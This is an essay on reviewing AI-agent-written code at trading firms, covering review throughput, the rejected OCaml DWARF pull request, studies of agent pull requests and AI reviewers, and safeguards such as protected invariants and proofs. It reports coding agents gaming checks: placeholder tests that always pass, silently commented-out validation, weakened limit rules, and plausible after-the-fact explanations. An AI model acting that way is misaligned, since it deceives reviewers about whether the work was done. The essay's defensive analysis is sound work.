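India's markets regulator, SEBI, accused Jane Street of manipulation in an interim order on July 3, 2025. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) reports that SEBI found the firm's trades had distorted an index of bank shares on 18 days to benefit its options positions. Jane Street denies this and argues that the shares rose or fell regardless of its trading (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). SEBI's temporary ban ended after the firm deposited the alleged gains of 48.4 billion rupees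 (about $503 million), but by early October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. On October 21, an appeals tribunal reserved its decision on whether SEBI must give the firm more records (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026). SEBI said the matter was still under investigation.

Source code is unlikely to settle such a dispute. Business Today's *Sebi tells SAT that Jane Street has enough data to respond* (2026) reports SEBI's view that Jane Street should explain the strategy and rationale behind its trades. A code reviewer could ask for the same explanation before a release and send doubtful cases to a lawyer. But the reviewer may see only part of the strategy, because one program can trade the shares and another the options.

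### How markets and rival programs respond

Reviewers can't tell from their firm's code how other traders will react to its orders. Suppose a program sells shares whenever the price has fallen by 1% since its last sale, and each of its sales pushes the price down by 0.6%. If something else pushes the price down by 1%, the program sells once and then stops, because its sale isn't enough to trigger another.

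Suppose another firm runs a program with the same rule. Both programs sell after the outside fall, and together they push the price down by 1.2%, which triggers both again. After ten rounds, they have lowered the price by about 11%, although neither would have done so alone. Each firm's reviewers could have read their own program perfectly and still missed the danger, because it depends on code they aren't allowed to see.

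Testing the new program on past market data would probably not reveal the problem either, because the data records how rivals responded to the orders the firm sent at the time. The new program will send different orders, and rivals may have changed their programs since. The firm can simulate a market with invented rivals, but then the result depends on how well its programmers have guessed what real rivals do.

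Many firms would therefore start a new program with small orders. This can expose many faults cheaply, but it may not expose this one. If both programs traded a tenth of the normal amount and moved the price a tenth as far, together they would lower it by only 0.12%, and neither would sell again. The trouble would start when the firms raised their limits.

An automatic limit could stop the programs even if nobody had foreseen the interaction. The European rule that a strategy must switch itself off after a set number of repetitions would break the loop, even if the firm knew nothing about its rival's code. If the limit were three repetitions, the price would fall by about 3.6% instead of 11%. But whoever switched the program back on wouldn't know whether the other firm's program was still running.

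## What changes when AI writes the code

People wrote trading code by hand when the faults at AXA Rosenberg and Citadel Securities went live, in 2007 and 2015. Coding agents can now write much of it. These are AI systems that read, write, run and repair code over many steps by themselves, usually after a person describes the task.

When an AI agent writes the code, reviewers can't be sure of several things they usually take for granted with a human author. A human can't write much more code than colleagues can read. Human authors also understand the change and can explain it, make the kinds of mistakes colleagues know, put visible care into good work, and want the program to do its job.

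### 25 days of reading for one day of code

Suppose a careful reader covers 600 lines a day. That would take less than an hour and a half at SmartBear's recommended maximum speed, but reviewers of order-sending code also have to look up the surrounding files and run the program. If agents write 5,000 lines a day and three people must read every file, each day's code adds 15,000 lines of reading, which takes 25 person-days. The reading time in person-days is the number of new lines times the number of readers per file, divided by 600.

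| New lines a day | Three readers | Two readers | One reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25 days | 16.7 days | 8.3 days |
| 2,500 | 12.5 days | 8.3 days | 4.2 days |
| 1,000 | 5 days | 3.3 days | 1.7 days |
| 200 | 1 day | 0.7 days | 0.3 days |

A firm with ten full-time reviewers could review 5,000 lines only by dropping the second reader, whose value is best supported by evidence.

The table also leaves out the programmer who gives the task to an agent. Someone who writes a change by hand knows what is in it before the review begins, but this programmer has to read the result to find out. Counting them as a fourth reader raises the 25 days to 33.

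Jane Street's OCaml code grew by an average of more than 25,000 lines per working day between 2016 and January 2025, mostly before agents could do much of the work. The firm could keep up with review because only a small part of its code is in the critical path and needs the strictest review. Keeping up becomes a serious problem when agents write a lot of critical-path code.

Speeding up code writing raises a team's output by less than the speedup, because the team still has to read the code. Suppose each person can write 100 lines or read 600 in a full day, and each line needs three readers. The team then spends a third of its time reading and finishes about 67 lines per person per day. If agents make writing ten times faster, reading takes up 83% of the team's time and output rises to 167 lines, only two and a half times as many. Even if writing took no time, the team couldn't finish more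 than 200 lines per person per day, because reading them would take the whole day.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern in real software, where human bottlenecks before release weakened the large gains from AI. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. In four major app marketplaces, it found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

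When agents submit more changes, more bad ones get through even if reviewers stay just as careful. In the earlier example, the careful approver let through 20 bad changes out of 1,000 submitted. With 5,000 changes and the same rates, 100 bad changes would get through, although the chance that any one approved change is bad would still be 2.3%. If the firm asked reviewers to read faster, and haste raised the share of bad changes they approve from 20% to 60%, 300 would get through. To keep the number at 20, reviewers would have to approve only 4% of bad changes, or the agents would have to produce bad changes 2% of the time instead of 10%.

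AI can also help reviewers read code, but *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI help reported more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones.

The pressure on reviewers is greatest where strangers can submit code. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) reports that proposed changes to the open-source project OpenClaw rose from two a week in December to 3,400 a week in February, while the share that maintainers merged fell from about 48% to less than 9.3%. One contributor submitted 106 changes in a day. A trading firm could tell an employee who did this to stop. Bathija's employer builds AI agents that review code, so it benefits from such reports. ezyang (2026) advises open-source maintainers to give each outside contributor one chance to hold their attention,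 and admits that this might once have seemed rude.

### A 13,000-line change to the OCaml compiler

In November 2025, OCaml's maintainers had to decide whether to accept a very large AI-written change. Joel Reymont, an OCaml user but not a professional compiler developer, wanted to debug OCaml programs on his Mac. A debugger lets a programmer pause a program and inspect it, but it needs information that connects the machine instructions to the source code. The standard format for this information is DWARF, and OCaml's compiler produced too little of it for him.

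Reymont announced his plan in the forum thread *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!* (2025), calling it a "scientific experiment of sorts" to see how far he could push AI. One reply advised him to consult people who knew the compiler before he spent more time on it. Another said developers were already building DWARF support for OxCaml, Jane Street's extended version of OCaml, and hoped to bring it into the main compiler the following year. It suggested that he help them.

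Reymont went ahead on his own. In *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)* (2025), he wrote that Anthropic's Claude produced most of the code over several days, while OpenAI's Codex reviewed it and Claude addressed the objections. Codex wrote roughly the last tenth because Claude kept getting stuck. Reymont wrote none of the code and described his part as "directing, shaping, cajoling and reviewing". He reported that all the tests passed and that the debugger worked, though it did not yet display records and variants properly.

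The change had more than 13,000 lines. Gabriel Scherer, one of OCaml's maintainers, turned it down. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* lists his reasons:

- The copyright was unclear, because the AI had named a real person as an author.
- Nobody had discussed the design with the maintainers first.
- The project had long had too few reviewers, and a change of this size was hard to review.
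- The maintainers might have to look after the code for years.
- The OxCaml developers were already working on the same feature.

One person reading 600 lines a day would need more than four working weeks to read the change, several times as long as the AI systems took to write it. If three people each read the whole change, they would spend a combined 65 working days on it.

Most of Scherer's reasons would apply to a flawless change of the same size, so his refusal is not evidence that the code was faulty. Reymont had a working feature that he and others wanted. He also argued that a long discussion before any code exists is incompatible with the most efficient way of using AI. In a reply that Reymont quotes, someone from the OCaml side agreed that the two ways of working were incompatible, without calling either one wrong, and said that the project lacked a clear policy on AI-assisted contributions.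 Agents had made the code much easier to write but little easier to check. A trading firm whose reviewers fall behind has the same choice between refusing code that may be good and approving code that nobody has read.

Splitting the change might have helped. That same week, Reymont offered a change of about 22,000 lines to a package for another language, Julia. In the forum thread *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, a programmer said that anyone who sent such a change to one of his packages should extract manageable pieces or start a separate package. Reymont replied that DWARF support can't be added piecemeal. The OxCaml developers also expected their version to be a large diff, but they had designed it and could answer questions about it.

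### Authors who can't explain the code

A reviewer who doesn't understand a line normally asks the author, but this didn't work well for the OCaml change. Some of its files named Mark Shinwell of Jane Street, who contributes to OxCaml, as an author. When somebody asked why, Reymont said the AI had chosen the attribution and he hadn't questioned it. When someone complained that the code seemed to be largely copied from OxCaml, he cited an AI analysis that had found substantial differences.

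Reymont said he could follow and reason about the implementation but wouldn't have known how to write it. That level of understanding may well be enough to find some faults. Several of Jane Street's partners also approved code they couldn't have written, but they could question the programmer who wrote it.

An agent can also answer questions about its code at any hour and at any length, but it may give a plausible reason whether or not that reason influenced the code. Suppose a program resends an order if it gets no answer within one second, and a reviewer asks why it doesn't wait for two. A programmer might say that the exchange normally answers within 300 milliseconds, or admit to guessing. An agent that copied the number from a similar program might give the same explanation, and the reviewer would have to check it. People also invent reasons after the fact, but colleagues who do it often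 get a reputation for it.

Some open-source projects now require contributors to understand the code they submit. According to the forum thread *Rejecting AI-generated code*, OCaml's policy rules out "low-effort productions of code that contributors do not understand". The Servo browser engine project gave a similar reason, quoted in Willison (2025), for its stricter policy. Its reviewers depend on contributors to write and test their code before submitting it, and found that AI tools make it easy to produce plausible-looking code that the contributor hasn't understood and often hasn't tested.

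A trading firm can enforce such a condition better than a volunteer project, because it can question its employees and they will usually still work there when the program fails. But it can't assume they understand the code. One anonymous participant in the OCaml discussion described, without giving figures, a company division that had fully adopted AI-written code. The code passed its tests, but serious security problems appeared later, and the developers no longer understood what they delivered.

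### Unfamiliar mistakes and cheap polish

People who review each other's code for years learn which mistakes to look for. They may know that one colleague forgets about time zones and that another copies a block of code and changes only three of the four names in it. But few reviewers would think to check for a false attribution like the one in the OCaml change, because a human programmer is unlikely to put a stranger's name on a new file by accident.

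If a whole firm uses the same agent, the agent may make the same mistake in many places. An agent that wrongly assumes an exchange quotes prices in pounds could put that assumption into the pricing program, the limit check and the tests, even if three different programmers asked for them. The tests would then pass and the limit check would not catch the error. But once somebody has found the mistake, the firm can search all its code for it. Reviewers can learn an agent's habits as they learn a colleague's, but they may have to start again when the firm switches to a new model.

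Polish used to help reviewers decide how closely to read code. Clear names, thorough comments and a full set of tests took effort, so they suggested that the author had been careful elsewhere. Danjou argues in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* that the effort of producing a diff used to be a proxy for commitment but no longer is. In *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code*, volunteers who maintain OCaml's package collection say they often use a "social signal" to judge whether a submission is reasonable.

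The formula for approvals shows how useful such a signal can be. If 10% of changes are bad, and 90% of the good ones but only 30% of the bad ones look polished, a polished change has a 3.6% chance of being bad. If an agent polishes 95% of its changes, good and bad alike, that chance rises to 10%. A reviewer who still reads polished code more quickly would then spend less time on changes that are as risky as any others.

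Some reviewers now find polished code suspicious. The OCaml discussion quotes the policy of OpenJDK, the project behind the main version of Java, which tells reviewers that code may be AI-generated if it seems "uncannily cheerful or meticulous". The same policy says that nobody can reliably tell the difference. One OCaml contributor didn't want to learn to spot AI-written code, saying that doing so could easily make people miserable. The skill would also be of limited use to a trading firm, which can require its programmers to say what an agent wrote and still needs to know whether the code is right.

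### Tests that test nothing

Human authors sometimes cut corners, and in the Two Sigma case an employee allegedly did worse. But most programmers want their code to work, if only because colleagues will know who wrote it. Reviewers can therefore usually assume that a sensibly named test checks what its name describes.

Reymont's Julia change broke this assumption. He wrote in *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl* that a person can keep an AI honest by asking whether it has taken shortcuts or replaced any tests with placeholders that do no real work, and that he had forgotten to ask at the end. The package's maintainer closed the change, complaining of unreviewed code with fake tests.

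For the rule that withdraws offers when a price is more than one second old, a stub might look like this:

```ocaml
let%test "withdraws offers when the price is stale" =
  (* simulate a stale price and check the open offers *)
  true
```

The test passes whatever the trading program does. A reviewer who opens the file will notice this at once, but the list of passed tests shows only a reassuring name. Some shortcuts are harder to catch. For example, a test could check that the program correctly calculates the age of a price but not that the offers disappear.

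Reviewers of an agent's code have to check whether it did the work at all, as well as whether the work is correct. This makes a missing case harder to interpret. A human author who omits one has probably overlooked it, and a comment usually resolves the problem. If an agent omitted it to finish sooner, it may have done the same elsewhere, so the reviewer has reason to reread the whole change.

### What reviewers did with 717 agent-written changes

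In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to coding agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes that an author asks a project to merge. The researchers started with 11,048 closed pull requests from five agents, all in popular open-source projects, and removed those without any human comment. The projects had merged 6,179 (63%) of the remaining 9,799. The researchers then read 353 rejected and 364 merged requests. Two people classified each one independently, and they agreed closely.

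| Rejected requests | Number | Merged requests | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear failure by the agent | 126 (35.7%) | No visible correction by reviewers | 288 (79.1%) |
| Workflow reason, such as a duplicate | 110 (31.2%) | Agent revised the code after feedback | 28 (7.7%) |
| No visible reason | 117 (33.1%) | Reviewer changed the code directly | 28 (7.7%) |
| | | Unclear | 20 (5.5%) |

Most rejections were not clearly the agent's fault, so the rejection rate overstates how often agents fail. If the sample is typical, reviewers rejected about 13% of all 9,799 requests for clear agent failures. Counting every unexplained rejection as a failure would raise that to 25%.

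The merged requests are more relevant to a trading firm but harder to interpret. When reviewers intervened, they commonly dealt with missing tests, test configuration or the project's conventions, and less often with what the code mainly did. In the other 79%, they may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or they may have only glanced at it. The study didn't measure how long they spent or check the merged code for later faults, so it can't provide *b*, the share of bad changes that reviewers let through.

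The amount of revision also differed widely between agents. Reviewers asked for changes or made them in 29 of the 49 merged requests from GitHub's Copilot, but in only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues think this partly reflects the projects, some of which have stricter tests and expect several rounds of revision. Such differences may also explain why AI-written contributions needed more rounds of review than human ones in research cited by Kamalı and colleagues. Peralta and colleagues had no human-written requests for comparison, so their study can't show whether reviewers are easier on agents than on people.

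A firm could get a clearer answer by planting faults in the code it sends for review, some copied from agents' real mistakes and some from employees'. It could tell half of the reviewers that a colleague wrote the change and the other half that an agent did. If reviewers missed more of the agents' mistakes regardless of what they were told, those mistakes would be harder to recognize. If they missed more of both kinds when told that an agent wrote the change, the label would be making them less careful, perhaps because they expected agents to be right.

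### How much people still do at Google

AI's share of Google's new code rose quickly, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the fall of 2025 and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google says human developers review this code.

In October 2026, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The report found that AI was automating some parts of the laboratory's research and development, with people still involved, but that the work as a whole had not become significantly faster.

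A programmer can steer an agent's change without checking it, because steering usually happens before or during the writing and review happens afterward. For example, a programmer might tell an agent to put the size limit in a different file, then approve the result without noticing that the new limit is ten times too high.

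## Which practices carry over to AI-written code

Carelessly approving an agent's change adds no protection. A firm could respond by taking people out of most reviews, or by giving them less to read and better tools for reading it. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher in Stockholm, argues for taking people out, while Ron Minsky of Jane Street argues for keeping them in.

### The case for letting agents review agents

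*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that a person can see little in a diff. An agent can write hundreds of lines that look plausible and fit together but contain subtle errors. Finding them would require running all the tests or tracing how data moves through the program, which people reading a diff on a screen are badly placed to do. Close reading is also so tiring that reviewers approve the change because it looks right and the tests pass. The firm then mistakenly believes it has a check. Because agents write faster than people read, the queue also grows, and reviewers feel more pressure to approve.

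A reviewing agent can read the full files, the tests, the documentation and the history of each function at any hour. Monperrus therefore wants independent agents to approve routine changes such as bug fixes and small features. People would decide only when the agents report uncertainty, or when a change is risky, introduces a new design, or affects regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

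Monperrus presents no new experiment. He supports the claim that people approve agents' code with little scrutiny by citing a 2015 Microsoft paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, written long before coding agents existed. Newer data give the claim some support. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' changes. As they gained experience, the share of changes they approved rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. The reviewers may have stopped reading closely, or they may have learned which changes they could trust. Approval rates and comment counts don't show which happened, because neither measures the faults reviewers missed.

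*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 32 people, suggests the opposite. Participants examined code just as thoroughly when it was labeled as AI-written, and spent longer on it. Both results could be right, because people in an experiment know they are being watched, while habits form over many ordinary reviews.

### The case for keeping people in the review

According to the summary of Minsky's 2026 talk, AI should make people more effective and help them understand their software. He argued that types, expect tests and code review had become more important at Jane Street. In June 2026 he gave part of the reason on Jane Street's blog, writing that agents are surprisingly good at reaching the goal a programmer sets but do much less to maintain the quality of the code around it. He thinks their code is improving but still tends to be overcomplicated, with odd bugs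 in unusual cases, and often breaks invariants the rest of the codebase relies on.

AI-written code can damage a codebase gradually, over many changes. An agent that needs the firm's position might write a new calculation instead of calling the existing function, and the change will work and pass its tests. After 20 such changes, the firm has 21 ways of calculating its position, and correcting one doesn't fix the other 20. A reviewer has to know the codebase to object to the first of these changes, and programmers who no longer read the code will gradually lose that knowledge, which they also need when a program malfunctions during trading hours.

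Minsky gives no counts of agents' bugs, and his post also recruits for a new team. His argument depends on how quickly agents get better at maintaining a codebase, which nobody can judge from a single month's experience.

### How far they disagree about trading code

Monperrus's exceptions bring his position on trading code close to Minsky's. Code that sends orders is high-risk, and in the European Union a designated person must authorize new algorithms and substantial updates. Monperrus also wants people to handle any change that depends on requirements unavailable to the agents, such as an exchange's undocumented behavior.

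Monperrus and Minsky still differ over the person's role. In a longer draft of *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus proposes that for most changes people read only a structured summary of what the agents agreed on. He expects regulators to accept "agent review certificates" as evidence of due diligence. Minsky wants people to understand the code itself. RTS 6 would probably allow a designated person to work either way, because it doesn't require anyone to read code. But someone who reads only the agents' summary is unlikely to reject a change because of a fault the agents missed.

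Monperrus's argument also has a gap when it comes to risky changes. If people can't find subtle errors in agents' code, they won't get better at it just because the code is dangerous. Having fewer changes to read would give them more time, which would solve the queue problem but only part of the false assurance problem, because they would still need help understanding what they read.

Somebody also has to decide which changes are routine. Open-source projects already seem to do this. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that among projects that skip some reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 41% of their refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. It also reports that the share of agents' changes merged without review fell from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% by February 2026,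 close to the rate for human changes.

A trading firm could not safely copy this order of priorities. In the earlier resending example, moving the limit check would count as refactoring, yet it let the firm send the same order twice. An unread change to a test may replace it with a stub that always passes, which would weaken every later approval that relies on that test. At Citadel Securities, the change that held back clients' trade reports may well have looked routine too.

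Pressure to produce more code can also lead a company to replace human review with AI before anyone has weighed the risks. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a mid-sized company whose management ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. The review workload grew just as much, and AI review largely replaced human review.

### Types as feedback for the agent

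A coding agent can compile its own code, read the error messages and try again before a person sees anything. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 16 models, from very small to large, 699 C programming tasks with up to five attempts at each. Access to a compiler raised the share of programs that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers measured how similar the programs were to reference solutions but did not test whether the programs worked.

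*Generative Compilation* (2026) did measure correctness. It gave stronger models feedback from the Rust compiler while they were still writing code. The table shows the results for translating programs. The last column is the share that compiled but did the wrong thing, calculated by subtracting the other two figures from 100%.

| Model | Failed to compile | Correct | Compiled but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
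| Opus 4.8, alone | 51.8% | 32.0% | 16.2% |
| Opus 4.8, with feedback | 2.6% | 62.3% | 35.1% |
| GPT 5.3, alone | 46.1% | 35.5% | 18.4% |
| GPT 5.3, with feedback | 1.8% | 61.8% | 36.4% |
| Kimi K2.7, alone | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Kimi K2.7, with feedback | 11.0% | 53.9% | 35.1% |

The feedback roughly doubled the number of correct programs. It also at least nearly doubled the number that compiled but were wrong, because many programs that had failed to compile now compiled but had other faults. About a third of Opus 4.8's compiled programs were wrong with or without feedback, so a reviewer should not take successful compilation as a sign that an agent's code is correct.

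Types help more when they can express more of the task. On a second set of tasks, involving updated library interfaces, Opus 4.8 with feedback produced no compile errors and got 86.7% right. An earlier method, described in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), let models write only code that fit the types. It cut TypeScript compile errors by more than half but raised the number of correct programs by only 3.5% to 5.5%.

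Stricter types may matter more when the model is weaker. In the case study *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, a team replaced a strong model with a weaker one that it ran on its own machines. The share of saved changes that were repairs rose from 48% to 87% in Python, and from 42% to 63% in TypeScript. The researchers think the TypeScript compiler exposed more errors before the agent saved its work. But the team used the two languages for different parts of one project, so other differences could explain some of the gap.

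OCaml is at a disadvantage because models have seen little of it. Jaffer, Ludlam and colleagues report in *Three steps for OCaml to crest the AI humps* that OCaml makes up no more than 0.003% of a large public collection of training code. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that models wrote fewer correct programs in OCaml and Haskell than in Java and Scala. GPT-3.5, an old model, failed to produce compilable OCaml in 43% of cases. Newer models do far better, and GPT-5 wrote about three times as many correct functional programs as GPT-3.5. One user in the forum thread *FP architecture patterns and "agentic programming"* moved a project from Go back to OCaml because agents wrote much better code in it. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the idea that a strict compiler can partly make up for a lack of training data.

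### How Jane Street trained its own model

Jane Street tried to overcome this shortage with its own code. In his 2025 talk, Crepezzi guessed that the firm had more OCaml than the rest of the world put together. Simply showing a model this code didn't work as hoped, so his team collected examples of programmers at work:

1. A tool saved the state of a programmer's files at short intervals, perhaps every 20 seconds, and recorded whether the code compiled.
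2. When the code went from failing to compiling, the team paired the error message with the edit that fixed it.
3. A language model wrote a detailed description of each edit and then shortened it until it resembled a request that a programmer might type.
4. In a later stage of training, the model received a reward when its code was valid OCaml, passed the type checker, compiled and passed the tests.

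The result reaches programmers through a shared service called AIDE, which works with several text editors. AIDE also lets the firm give one model to half its programmers and another to the rest, then compare how often each group accepts the suggestions. This comparison can't replace a count of faults, because programmers may accept a wrong suggestion that looks good.

Rewards for passing checks can also teach a model to remove the obstacle instead of solving the problem. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists an incident in which an agent silently commented out data validation code to deal with a type error. Types protect the reader best where such a shortcut can't work. In the earlier `Request` example, no trading strategy, whether written by a person or an agent, can send an unchecked order. Minsky calls such rules universal guarantees and considers them especially useful with agents.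 A firm still has to guard against `Obj.magic` and careless changes to the `Request` module itself.

Crepezzi's account covers one firm that uses an unusual language and tools it built itself, so it is weak evidence of how agents work at trading firms that use C++ and Python.

### Small diffs at the agent's expense

Programmers sometimes resist splitting up their work because it takes time. But an agent can split a 600-line change into twelve pieces in minutes, and redo the split if the reviewer dislikes it. Jane Street designed its editing model for changes of up to 100 lines. Its human programmers seem less disciplined, since Crepezzi said that features often had 500 to 1,000 lines, far more than the firm's earlier figures suggest.

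Splitting 5,000 lines a day into 100 features of 50 lines each still leaves reviewers with 5,000 lines to read. It saves them time only if some of the features need less attention. For example, a firm could require agents to put pure renaming in separate features and have a tool confirm that the compiled program is unchanged. Reviewers could then concentrate on the features that change what the program does.

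When code changes are split into more and smaller pieces, more faults also go unseen in any single diff. An agent can help by combining several months' changes into one diff for a person to read.

### What AI reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from open-source projects and 800 from one large company's private code. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The reviewing agent could explore the code as it stood at the time, was not told that there was a bug, and listed its findings in order of severity. On the open-source changes, Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

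Opus 5 missed 28% of bugs, which would be good for a human reviewer. But it listed about six findings per change, and the study didn't measure how many were false alarms. A firm that rejected every change with a finding would probably reject most of its good changes too, so someone has to judge which findings matter.

The agents' performance also fell by up to 25.5% on the company's private code. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Trading code is also private and depends on knowledge of markets. The test covered five languages, but not OCaml. On the open-source changes, agents were less likely to find bugs in large or mixed diffs, so small diffs help agents as well as people.

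Some failures would be hard for a person to predict. In one task, the author's description and a code comment both gave the intended behavior of a condition, but the code did something else. Every model accepted it. Agents write many comments, so a reviewing agent may often see a confident explanation of code that doesn't work. A firm could reduce this risk by removing comments and descriptions from the version that one of its AI reviewers sees.

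### Several AI reviewers with similar blind spots

By the formula for several reviewers, three reviews that each find 65.6% of bugs should together find about 96% if their misses are unrelated. When Yang and colleagues combined three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of human-caught bugs that the model found rose only from 65.6% to 68.0%. Five reviews raised it to 70.4%, and three reviews by different models reached 66.8%. The agent that merged the reviews may have discarded some correct findings, so shared blind spots may not explain all of the shortfall. Asking a single agent to be more thorough often gained more than combining reviews, and added about a tenth to the cost.

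Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a larger benefit from mixing models. He used 30 pieces of AI-written code and text with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different company's model found 56.7%. The other company's model may simply have been better at reviewing, because two reviews by it did not differ significantly from the mixed pair. The evidence is weak at best, since Song worked alone and had to discard some records whose origin he couldn't confirm.

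Review by a different model can also make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex write solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and returned a final version. The table shows how many final versions passed hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
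|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired three faulty programs and broke 13 working ones. Running the tests afterwards would have exposed many of these mistakes. A trading firm can also let a reviewing agent comment on code but not edit it.

These results weaken Monperrus's proposal to reduce missed faults by requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes in. Agreement adds little when the reviewers miss the same faults, and the models available in 2026 missed many of the same ones.

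### What people overlook after an AI review

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the open-source bugs. That figure depends on people still finding the same bugs after an agent has commented, which is doubtful. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews redirected experts' attention towards minor problems and saved them no time.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, saw signs of the same thing in 1.02 million changes to 207 open-source projects. In most reviews that an agent opened, the agent posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. One person admitted they couldn't reproduce the bug but called the fix "very reasonable", and the project merged it. These reviews were faster than human reviews in two of the three groups of projects. The researchers also found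 more warning signs in AI-assisted reviews, but the main one was that the same reviewer handled at least half of an author's changes. A project with a single AI reviewer will almost always show that sign, whatever the quality of its code.

Human reviewers may be most useful for noticing missing content. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied changes to the files in which projects write instructions for coding agents. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of human comments and 5.4% of AI comments, while formatting accounted for 2.8% and 19.0%. Three AI reviewers together raised only 6.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. These files contain instructions rather than code, and many of the concerns were matters of judgment, so the result doesn't contradict the much higher rates for bugs. But reviewers at a trading firm face similar questions about code, such as whether a new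 strategy needs a limit that nobody has written.

A firm could ask reviewers to write down their own concerns before they see the agent's. Reviews would be somewhat slower, but the agent's concerns could no longer steer the reviewers' attention. The firm could test whether this order catches more faults by planting some in the code.

Jane Street's first attempt at AI review failed in a different way. Crepezzi's team spent months training a model on the firm's human reviews. As he remembers it, when the team gave the model a change to review, it responded that it would do the review tomorrow.

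### Short rules that the agent can't rewrite

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can only compare the code with itself. An invariant gives the reviewer something else to compare it with. The rule that the position plus open orders must stay within the limit took one line of OCaml. It stays one line even if an agent writes 2,000 lines of code that must obey it, so a person can read it very carefully.

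The agent must not be able to weaken the rule on the way. It could do so openly, with a change like this:

```diff
- let within_limit s = s.position + s.open_buys <= s.limit
+ let within_limit s =
+   s.replacing_order || s.position + s.open_buys <= s.limit
```

Every test would pass, and the program could exceed its limit whenever it replaced an order. If the rule is in a file with its own required reviewers, Iron would block this change until those reviewers had read it. A less obvious change would leave the rule alone and edit another file so that `open_buys` leaves out some orders. An agent could also narrow the generator of a property-based test so that it never produces a late fill. The protected files therefore have to include the rule, the definitions it uses, and the generator. The firm can also run the old tests on the new code before it accepts any change to the tests.

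Jaffer and colleagues describe a way of working that gives people short texts to read from the start. OCaml programmers can put a module's types and the list of its functions in an interface file, separate from the code. In this method:

1. The agent writes only the interface files, and the compiler checks that they fit together.
2. A person reads them and corrects the design.
3. The agent writes small programs that use the interfaces. These pass the type checker but can't run yet, because the functions don't exist.
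4. Once the person is satisfied, the agent writes the code one module at a time.

An interface file can show that `send` accepts only checked requests but not that `check` compares the right numbers, so the person still has to read `check` or state what it must do. Jaffer and colleagues teach this method to students but found that few of the programmers around them used it.

Expect tests also give the reviewer a short text to read, the program's printed output before and after the change. But an AI agent trying to make the tests pass can save a wrong result as the expected output as easily as a right one, so a firm should have the reviewer approve each change to the stored output.

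Not everyone thinks people need to read anything after such checks. An engineer's essay, *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, reports from personal experience that one workflow with heavy testing and no review produced better quality than any review-based workflow its author had seen. This supports Monperrus where tests can reproduce the conditions a program will face, which is harder when the program's orders change how other traders behave.

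### Jane Street's turn to formal verification

Jane Street long considered formal methods too expensive, except in special cases such as hardware design. Minsky's example was seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers proved correct. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 25 person-years, with about 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code. At that rate, 5,000 lines of order-sending code would take 2,500 person-days, or roughly ten years for one programmer, and later changes would need further proofs.

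In June 2026 he announced that Jane Street was building a team for formal methods, and said coding agents had changed his mind. Models can do much of the drudgery of writing proofs and can handle technical details of proof tools that most programmers never learn. Proofs are also more useful now, because they can spare people part of the work of checking an agent's code, and a failed proof gives the agent precise feedback, as a type error does. Others are building similar tools, including one listed in *be right* (2026) that uses the proof checker Lean to let agents reason about code.

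Proofs also suit agents because a proof checker rejects a faulty proof however convincing it sounds, while a reviewer reading an agent's explanation has to decide whether to believe it. The agent can therefore make hundreds of failed attempts without harm. Proof tools usually let a programmer assume a statement without proving it, so a firm would have to ban this in finished work, much as it bans `Obj.magic`.
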